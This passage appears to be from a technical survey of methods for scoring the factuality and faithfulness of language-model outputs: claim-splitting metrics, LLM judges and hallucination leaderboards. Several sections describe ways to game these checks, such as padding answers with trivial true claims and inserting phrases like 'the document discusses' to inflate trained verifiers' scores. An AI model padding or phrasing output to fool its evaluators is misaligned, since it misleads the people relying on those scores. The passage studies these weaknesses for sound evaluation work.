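*f*(*y*) = number of facts in *A* that *C* supports / number of facts in *A*

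A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the questions it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether *C* supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that *C* doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the conditions.

FActScore collected biographies of 183 people from each of three systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into facts, and freelancers corrected the split. Other freelancers then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. The work cost $4 per biography.

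| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | Supported share of relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the treatment of irrelevant facts matters. FActScore counts them as failures. PerplexityAI, which answers from web searches, often copied irrelevant search results, so its score understates the accuracy of its relevant statements.

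To automate the labelling, Min and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia passages for each fact and asked a language model whether the fact was true. They report that this came within 2 points of the human score, but only when the best version of the method was used for each system. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Someone evaluating a new model without human labels cannot know which version to trust, although the two versions they recommend ranked all three systems correctly.

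SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. It extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites them to clarify vague references and drops irrelevant ones. An LLM then writes search queries and judges each claim from the results. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE only on FActScore's biographies, and that its relevance filter sometimes removes claims that need checking. *FactAlign* (2024) compares SAFE with a version that uses Wikipedia instead of Google. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82, so the choice of evidence seems to affect the number of unsupported claims more.

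Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for answers that mix facts with advice, opinions or fiction. FActScore and SAFE treat "I am 1000% better" as a claim to check, but VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. It extracts claims one sentence at a time, using up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. It then searches Google for each claim and has an LLM judge the claim against up to ten results.

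Three annotators compared claims that VeriScore and SAFE had extracted from the same texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments (93%). But the researchers had told them to prefer lists with less unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce, and had left out SAFE's relevance filter to save money. In a second study, annotators compared 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of the claims it labels unsupported are ones the search did not settle.

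SAFE and VeriScore also penalise short answers. They treat *K* supported claims as enough for full recall:

precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = min(supported claims / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in answers of the same kind. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.9, but if *K* is 20, its recall is 0.45 and its F1@20 is 0.6. The choice of *K* can change which model scores highest. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

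These metrics measure different things, although their scores look alike:

| Metric | Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS, FEQA, QAFactEval | The source document | Faithfulness |
| QuestEval | The source document | Faithfulness and completeness |
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Factuality |
| SAFE, VeriScore | Google results | Factuality |

PerplexityAI's 71.5% score therefore doesn't measure how faithful its answers were to the pages it retrieved. An evaluator can measure faithfulness by checking claims against the system's own source, as the RAG testing toolkit RAGAS does with retrieved passages.

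### How finely to split

The sentence "The council approved the bridge on Friday by seven votes to four" gets the day wrong. Treated as a single claim, it scores 0%. An LLM might instead split it into three claims, about the approval, the day and the vote. Two of these are supported, so the score is 67%. If the LLM also lists "The council held a vote" and "The plan concerns a bridge", four of the five claims are supported and the score rises to 80%. The strict rule fails the sentence in all three cases.

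Different methods often split the same text into different numbers of claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a study in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 33, depending on the method. SAFE divided one description of a museum into four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Other statements lose meaning when an LLM splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Evidence that the impeachment happened and that the principle exists does not show that one led to the other.

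No single level of detail suits every text, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) points out that fixed splitting rules work poorly when some passages contain many more facts than others. Two FActScores are comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

### Restoring context

A checker can't verify "he won" without context showing who won what. FActScore leaves pronouns in place, so its claims include "His notable film credits include The Game." Replacing the pronoun with a name may not be enough, because people can share a name. Gunjal and Durrett use the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer whom a generated biography credits with an athletics medal. A page about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm the medal claim.

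A molecular fact is a claim with just enough added information to make it unambiguous, such as a description of its subject as "the Swedish footballer". Adding her date of birth would be too much, because a page that confirmed the main point but not the date would no longer support the claim.

The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. The checker had to reach the right verdict and, for supported claims, find the evidence on the right person's page.

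| Form of the claim | Average length | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context added | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting prompt | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Context helped, but even the best method led to the right verdict on fewer than four in ten unsupported claims. These biographies were an especially hard case. In a summary of a single source, it is usually clearer who "he" is, unless the source mentions several people.

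Adding too much context to a claim causes false alarms. In one example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". A source that gives the year but doesn't call the album a compilation doesn't support the new version, even though the original claim was right. Gunjal and Durrett found that rewriting added harmful extra content to 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt.

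### Lost, altered and trivial claims

If the splitter leaves out an unsupported claim, the checker cannot catch it. A splitter can also correct an error by accident. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the LLM splitter writes the true date when it extracts the claim, the checker counts the date as correct even though the original text had it wrong.

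Two checks suggest that such faults have become rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 needed context that the splitter had left out. For *VetScore* (2026), a metric for answers about veterinary medicine, researchers checked 120 text segments in a similar way and found faults in 11. Most were small shifts in meaning or incomplete splits, and none were omitted or invented claims. Correcting the faults changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 across all 120 segments.

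Trivial claims are harder to deal with, because each one is a correct extraction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They trained GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to write biographies full of such statements, and its FActScore was 82.2%. Mistral-7B, a much stronger model writing normally, scored 54.0%. SAFE also scored GPT-2 higher, at 70.3% compared with 61.7% for Mistral.

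Their filter, CORE, removes any claim that another selected claim entails. It also weights each remaining claim *c* by how surprising it is, given a list *H* of things that are true of almost anyone:

weight(*c*) = −log P(*c* | *H*)

A claim that is nearly certain given *H* has a weight close to zero, and CORE drops it. With this filter, GPT-2's FActScore fell to 0.7%, while Mistral's fell only to 49.6%.

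These biographies were a deliberate attack, and ordinary texts contain less padding. In *DnDScore* (2024), removing duplicate claims with CORE changed FActScore by less than two points for most splitting methods and by almost four points for one method. Padding is a greater risk when developers train a model to raise its score, since adding empty statements is an easy way to raise it. Padding does not help under the strict rule, because a supported claim can't make up for an unsupported one.

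### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

Splitting a text into claims shows where an error is, but it doesn't always make the checker more accurate. In the tests for *MiniCheck*, dividing each claim into two to four atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller verifiers. It also cost two to four times as much. Those claims were mostly single sentences, so splitting them had less to offer than splitting a whole summary would.

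False alarms explain part of this result. If a verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each supported part, it will reject about 19% of supported four-part claims under the strict rule. Splitting has to catch enough additional errors to make up for that. Relaxing the rule to a majority vote would bring back the original problem, because a claim with two supported parts and one contradicted part would pass.

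Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the benefit of splitting a claim depends on how well the evidence fits each part. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each one. Splitting improved the model's verdicts on the rumours when each smaller claim was paired with its own evidence, but did not help and often did harm when all the evidence was repeated after each smaller claim. Splitting also gave no benefit on two other datasets, which had no evidence matched to each part. In the main comparison, the model was also given the correct verdict on each smaller claim, so the results show the most that splitting could achieve. When these verdicts were predicted instead, a confident mistake about one part did more damage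 than an answer of "unverified".

Splitting can also make verdicts worse. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions had this effect because some questions led the LLM into side issues. Training the splitter may help. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to split claims for a particular verifier averaged 71.4% balanced accuracy over six tests, higher than the other splitting methods.

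There is little reason to expect that splitting a short claim will improve a capable LLM's verdict. The case for splitting a ten-sentence summary is stronger, because an evaluator needs to know which sentence to fix.

### From claims to whole answers

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 3% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is:

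1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

If 3% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, the chance that a ten-claim answer contains at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. For 30 claims, a typical number for the biographies in FActScore, it is 60%. A developer can therefore correctly report that 97% of claims are supported even though about a quarter of ten-claim answers contain an error. Keeping 95% of ten-claim answers free of errors would require an error rate of about 0.5% per claim.

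In practice, errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found more of them late in a biography, possibly because one false statement leads to others. With the same 3% error rate and ten claims per answer, the share of answers with an error could be as low as 3%, if every claim in a bad answer were wrong, or as high as 30%, if no answer had more than one error. The rate per claim doesn't determine the rate per answer, so an evaluator has to measure both.

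The score also depends on how the results are averaged. If one answer has two claims, one of them unsupported, and another has 18 claims, all supported, pooling the claims gives 19 out of 20, or 95%. Averaging the two answers' scores, as FActScore does, gives 75%. Under the strict rule, which requires every claim in an answer to be supported, 50% of the answers are faithful.

A checker's mistakes also accumulate across the claims in an answer. If 3% of claims are unsupported, a checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of supported claims will flag about 7% of all claims. With ten independent claims per answer, it will flag 53% of answers, about twice the 26% that actually contain an unsupported claim.

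## Prompting a language model to judge

FActScore and VeriScore hand parts of their work to a general-purpose LLM, such as listing claims or comparing them with evidence. An evaluator can also have an LLM judge do the whole job from a single prompt. For Summary A of the bridge example, the prompt could be:

> Decide whether the source supports everything in the summary. Use only the source, even if you know more about the subject. Do not mark the summary down for leaving things out.
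>
> Source: The council approved the bridge on Tuesday by seven votes to four. Work will start in March.
>
> Summary: The council rejected the bridge on Tuesday.
>
> List each statement in the summary. Beside it, copy the words of the source that support or contradict it, or write "none". Then give your reasons in one or two sentences. End with a single word, SUPPORTED or UNSUPPORTED.

A good response would compare "The council approved the bridge" with the claim that the council rejected it, and end with UNSUPPORTED. A program then reads the last word and adds it to the count.

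The instructions also define what counts as an error. If they say "Use only the source", a true statement that the source doesn't support is an error. An evaluator who wants to allow such statements can rewrite that instruction in a minute, whereas changing a trained verifier would probably require new training data.

### From ChatGPT to current judges

Researchers began testing ChatGPT as a judge within months of its release in November 2022. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023), Luo, Xie and Ananiadou had it classify summaries as consistent or inconsistent, choose between summaries, and rate them. It generally did better than earlier metrics, without any training for the task. But some of its reasoning was wrong, and it tended to prefer wording close to the source, a weakness Falke and colleagues had already suspected in NLI models. Jiaan Wang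 and colleagues evaluated text quality more broadly in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023). In most of their tests, ChatGPT matched or beat earlier metrics in agreement with human ratings, though it could do worse on datasets whose ratings depended heavily on reference texts.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested Luo and colleagues' prompt with newer models on four collections of labelled summaries. GPT-4o had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77.4%. The best trained verifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, reached 73.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, reached only 58.2% with the same prompt. Prompting is therefore a good substitute for training only if the model is strong.

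A four-point lead would hardly justify the extra expense by itself, but LLM judges also need no training examples and can read a long source in one piece. Some benchmarks now include documents of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), which MiniCheck-FT5 would have to split into about 50 chunks.

A judge can also explain its verdict, which a classifier's score does not do. Tamber and colleagues give the example of a Grok-3 summary of a news report about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The judge pointed out that the summary called the plant's product "carcinogenic", while the report called it "reportedly carcinogenic". It also objected to the summary's statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because the report said the plant was only planned for Xiamen before protests led the government to move it. An editor may accept the first objection and think the second too strict,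 since the report itself uses the word "relocate".

Vectara, which sells RAG software and its own trained classifier, argued against LLM judges in *HHEM 2.1* (2024). It called them slow and expensive, and warned of an "echo chamber" when an LLM assesses the output of a similar LLM.

### Choices in the design

The sample prompt asks for one of two verdicts. A rating from 1 to 5 can record degrees of error, but someone has to choose a cut-off before reporting what share of summaries are unfaithful. Finer categories may also be unreliable. Tamber and colleagues tried adding a third verdict for "benign" hallucinations, meaning additions that world knowledge supports. Annotators had labelled 84 summaries benign. The judge labelled 10 of them benign and 51 consistent, and grouped 23 with the serious errors, so the researchers went back to two verdicts.

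Another choice is whether to judge the whole text at once or claim by claim. The table gives average balanced accuracy on the same four collections. For the general LLMs, the whole-summary figure comes from the better-scoring of two prompts.

| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 58.6% |
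| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting the text into claims helped the weaker checkers and slightly hurt the stronger ones. The prompts may account for part of the difference for the LLMs, because the claim-by-claim test used a different prompt, taken from RAGAS. The sample prompt is a compromise, since the judge lists the claims itself but sees the whole summary while checking them.

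The order of reasons and verdict also matters. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so reasons written after the verdict can justify it but not change it. The prompt by Luo and colleagues asks for the reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. Models such as o3-mini already reason before they answer, so the order in the prompt probably matters less for them.

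Quoted evidence makes a verdict easier to check because a program can search the source for the quotation and reject the verdict if the judge made it up. The program can't tell whether a genuine quotation supports the claim. When the judge finds nothing to quote, as with an invented price for the bridge, it answers "none", which could be wrong if it overlooked a relevant sentence.

Small changes to the wording of a judging prompt can greatly change the results. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a prompt on 320 responses that people had labelled. The published precision and recall imply that 252 of the responses were grounded, meaning supported by the document, and 68 were not. With the older prompt, GPT-5 correctly flagged 19 of the ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 18 of the grounded ones. With a slightly modified prompt, it correctly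 flagged 46 and wrongly flagged 69. In total, it flagged 12% of the responses with the older prompt and 36% with the modified one, while people had labelled 21% ungrounded. The modified prompt had higher balanced accuracy (70% against 60%) but lower plain accuracy (72% against 79%). A hallucination rate from an LLM judge is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

### G-Eval's weighted score

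If a judge rates summaries from 1 to 5, many of them will get the same rating. G-Eval, which Yang Liu and five colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the model's probabilities to separate them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it works. The LLM first writes its own list of evaluation steps for the quality in question. It then receives those steps with the text, and the evaluator reads off the probability *P*(*s*) that the model gives to each score *s*:

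G-Eval score = Σ *s* × *P*(*s*) / Σ *P*(*s*), for *s* from 1 to 5

Dividing by the sum corrects for any probability that the model gives to tokens other than the five scores. Suppose two summaries produce these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| Second summary | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4.2 |

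The most probable rating is 4 for both, so an ordinary judge would usually score them as equal, but the weighted score is higher for the second. Dividing by the maximum then gives final scores of 0.76 and 0.84. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, not 0, which is easy to forget when setting a threshold.

The same arithmetic works on any numerical scale. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates how well answers fit human values on a scale from 0 to 100. If it gives 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the weighted score is 34.

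When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them by asking the model the same question repeatedly. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) reports running the judge 20 times at a temperature of 1, which makes the model pick each token in proportion to its probability. If 3 runs return a score of 3, 12 return a 4 and 5 return a 5, the average score is 4.1. With so few runs, chance could easily move the average by 0.1 or 0.2, and the evaluator pays for 20 judgments instead of one.

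According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, G-Eval agrees with human ratings better than a plain request for a score does, especially on qualities such as coherence and consistency. That makes it useful for ranking. It is less suited to the strict rule because it averages over possible scores. A summary gets a 3 whether the judge puts all its probability on 3 or splits it evenly between 1 and 5, though in the first case the summary is probably slightly flawed and in the second it is either perfect or badly wrong.

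### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has ranked LLMs by hallucination rate on its *Hallucination Leaderboard* since 2023. Each model summarises the same articles, with instructions to use only what is in them. A trained classifier called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, then scores every summary. In the first edition, dated 1 November 2023, GPT-4 had a rate of 3.0% and Llama 2 70B had 5.1%. The articles came mostly from news sites and Wikipedia, and half of them were shorter than about 217 words.

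By August 2025, the leading models on Vectara's leaderboard all had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 0.9%. The test set had about 1,000 articles, so these models differed by at most about three summaries. Late in 2025, Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are technically difficult, like a manual for an electronic device. The new prompt forbids inference as well as outside knowledge and limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length.

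Rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Surprisingly, a small, cheap model beat several of the most capable ones of the time. Stronger models may add more inferences of their own, or HHEM may mistake their freer paraphrases for errors, but we can't tell which from the rates alone.

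The leaderboard still relies on a classifier, HHEM, which gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a software company's guide to the ranking, lists May 2026 as its latest update and HHEM-2.3 as the version in use. Outsiders can't reproduce the results because HHEM-2.3 is a commercial product and the articles are private. They can download only an earlier version, HHEM-2.1-Open, which may behave differently.

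### FaithBench and its hard cases

To find out where checkers go wrong, Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from articles on Vectara's original leaderboard. They selected 75 articles, looking for those whose summaries the checkers disagreed about most. The checkers were HHEM, two other trained models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as judges using Luo and colleagues' prompt. Each article had summaries by ten LLMs, and annotators marked the hallucinations in all 750 summaries.

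Existing checkers did little better than chance on them. Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable cases and measured balanced accuracy on whole summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 55.7%. The best LLM judge prompted without examples, o3-mini, scored 68.8%.

The selection partly explains this. If two checkers give opposite verdicts on every summary in a collection, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy is 50% however good they are elsewhere. FaithBench is less extreme, because the researchers chose whole articles and used more than two checkers. Many of the summaries must also be hard in themselves, because Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did badly even though it was not used in the selection. But a checker's score on FaithBench is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, for instance, reached 79.4%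 on RAGTruth's summaries.

### FaithJudge: showing the judge other models' errors

Tamber and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, used these annotations to build a better judge, called FaithJudge. It gives an LLM the article, the summary to check, and other models' summaries of the same article with the annotators' notes on them. The notes show which words are unsupported, how serious each error is, and which part of the source shows it. The judge can learn from them what is easy to get wrong in this article and how strict the annotators were.

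Every FaithBench article has ten annotated summaries, so the researchers could test the method by hiding the labels of one summary and giving the judge the other nine as examples.

| Judge | Best result without examples | With FaithJudge's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |

The examples raised the balanced accuracy of the three stronger models by 11 to 15 points but did not improve that of the smallest Llama. With o3-mini, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with a clear, unwanted hallucination (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13%). It flagged 40% of the benign cases and 57% of the questionable ones. With more examples, the judge caught noticeably more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms.

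FaithBench may exaggerate the benefit of examples, since the researchers chose its articles to defeat judges without them. On RAGTruth, which covers question answering and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries, the examples added between 4 and 10 points. Some of the gain may also come from several models misreading an article in the same way, so that the notes on one summary nearly reveal the correct judgment of the next. Using those notes is legitimate on a benchmark with fixed articles, but a company can't use this method to monitor answers drawn from new documents, because nobody has annotated other answers from those documents.

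This requirement also helps explain why Vectara's main leaderboard still runs on HHEM. Annotating several summaries for each of its 7,700 articles would take a lot of work, and FaithJudge's ranking uses only 511 sources. But FaithJudge seems to rank models more accurately. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, it reversed the order given by human annotations for 6 pairs, while Vectara's original leaderboard reversed 16. If there were no ties, those figures correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.73 and 0.29. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM, which had ranked the models on a different and generally easier set of articles.

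Tamber and colleagues also tested whether several judges are better than one. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four models, including o3-mini, scored 80.2%, lower than o3-mini alone. The weaker models outvoted it when it was right. In a second test with three more evenly matched models, the vote beat each individual judge on three of four tasks, by up to 3 points. The researchers still kept a single judge to save money.

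The choice of judge affects the reported hallucination rate more than the ranking of models. o3-mini labeled 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 511 responses (10%) as hallucinated, while Llama 4 Maverick labeled 71 (14%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging its own responses, labeled 31 (6%). All three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models.

In results Tamber and colleagues presented in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, at 6.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7%. The rate was 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

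### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's benchmark avoids the need for annotated examples by averaging the verdicts of strong judges. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains 1,719 tasks, about half of them private. Each task consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to rely only on the document. People wrote the requests and avoided any that called for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

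A model could score well on faithfulness by giving almost no information. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user asking for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each response is eligible, meaning that it properly addresses the request. They check faithfulness under the strict rule, except that statements that need no support don't count against a response. Each judge's score for the model is the share of responses that pass. The model's final score is the average across judges, with every ineligible response counted as a failure.

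*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes the first version, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second version on 9 December 2025. It keeps the tasks but uses only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with the modified prompt. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, holds the private tasks and runs the tests.

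The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues published make it possible to work out how each judge did on the 320 labelled responses:

| Judge | Version | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 33 | 42 |
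| GPT-5 | Second | 46 | 69 |

The judges in the first version missed most of the ungrounded responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the five, at 81%, because it passed nearly every response. The researchers chose the new judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses, giving the rarer class equal weight. Even so, the new judges miss many errors. A judge that passed every response would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either new judge.

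Stricter judging probably accounts for much of the drop in scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version with 83.6%. In December 2025, the best model on the same tasks was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3 36.2%, each with a margin of error of about two points. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

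These scores don't estimate how often a model stays faithful, because the judges also fail some grounded responses. On the labelled set, the two judges passed an average of 78% of the grounded responses. If that rate held for every model, a model that never departed from the document would also score about 78%, barely above GPT-5.2. But 320 responses are too few to conclude that GPT-5.2 is close to perfect, and the judges may make more mistakes with some models than with others.

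The same model can look very different on the three leaderboards:

| Model | Vectara's new leaderboard | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 6.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 11.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% | – | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | – | 31.0% |

The first two columns give the share of responses with hallucinations, and the third gives the share that failed for any reason. The leaderboards differ in their tasks, lengths, judges and treatment of refusals and empty answers. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and reports them separately, while FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding count unusable responses as failures. A company could correctly cite a failure rate of either 12% or 54% for GPT-4.1, depending on which of these respectable leaderboards it used.

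### Accuracy and cost in 2026

The judges used in FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge all date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, the general-purpose LLM in GauntletScore reached 79.6%, about a point above the better decision model. That test used shorter texts and many single claims, so it doesn't show how much judges have improved at assessing long responses.

Token prices vary by model and change often, but the number of tokens the judges process is easy to estimate. FACTS Grounding uses two judges, each giving two verdicts on each of 1,719 responses, for a total of 6,876 verdicts per tested model. If every document were the maximum length and were reread for each verdict, the judges would process about 220 million tokens. The real total is lower because many documents are much shorter. FaithJudge needs only one verdict per response, but its prompt also contains the annotated summaries. A G-Eval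 score from 20 runs requires 20 verdicts.

A research group that tests a few models a month can probably afford this. It is harder to justify for live monitoring, where the judge must read the retrieved passages again for each answer while the customer waits. A team can reduce the expense by sending the judge only a random sample of answers, or only those a cheaper verifier flags as doubtful. The random sample gives a better estimate of the overall error rate, because the doubtful answers will contain more errors than usual.

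## How LLM judges go wrong

A judge's accuracy doesn't show what its verdicts depend on. A claim that the source supports is usually true and often repeats the source's wording, so a judge can score well by responding to truth or shared wording instead of support. Researchers separate these by changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest the same. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, did this with six metrics: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text) and an LLM judge. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that Jiaan Wang and colleagues had written for ChatGPT.

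### Four tests of six metrics

Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human labels using only surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. Every metric had a lower AUC on the hard summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini fell less. Some of the drop may come from how the summaries were sorted, because a summary with a wrong human label is likely to end up in the hard group. A metric that judges such a summary correctly is counted as wrong.

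The second test paired summaries containing known errors with versions that a person had corrected using as few changes as possible. GPT-4 also rewrote summaries in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing. A good metric's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a harmless rewrite. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not score the corrected versions higher. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a summary a lower score when GPT-4 rephrased it with a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". Scores from four of the metrics also rose sharply when the researchers added random source sentences to a summary and left its error in place. Any score that averages over sentences will rise in that case, but the summary still fails under the strict rule. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished corrections from harmless changes.

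For the third test, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary follows from the document. Adding either to a summary raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting an error did. The phrases alone, with no summary, scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. In one extreme example, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The increases were often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and small ones such as Llama-7B. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave hardly changed.

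GPT-4o-mini did worse in the last test, in which the source contradicted what the judge had presumably learned in training. The researchers used claims from Wikipedia, false versions of those claims, and articles altered to agree with the false versions. An invented example shows the four combinations:

| Summary | Genuine article: "born in Paris" | Altered article: "born in Rome" |
|---|---|---|
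| "She was born in Paris." | Supported and true | Unsupported but true |
| "She was born in Rome." | Unsupported and false | Supported but false |

GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with genuine articles and 3.1% with altered articles. The gap between the average scores of supported and unsupported summaries also shrank when the articles were altered. The judge still put the great majority of pairs in the right order, but its errors would be concentrated in sources that differ from common knowledge, such as fiction or a page with a recently changed permit fee, where users most need a faithful answer.

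### Knowledge that overrides the source

An LLM judge can assess a claim by comparing it with the source or by recalling what it learned in training, but recall is less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact with and without the source. The judges' balanced accuracy was 78% to 80% with it and 57% to 59% without it.

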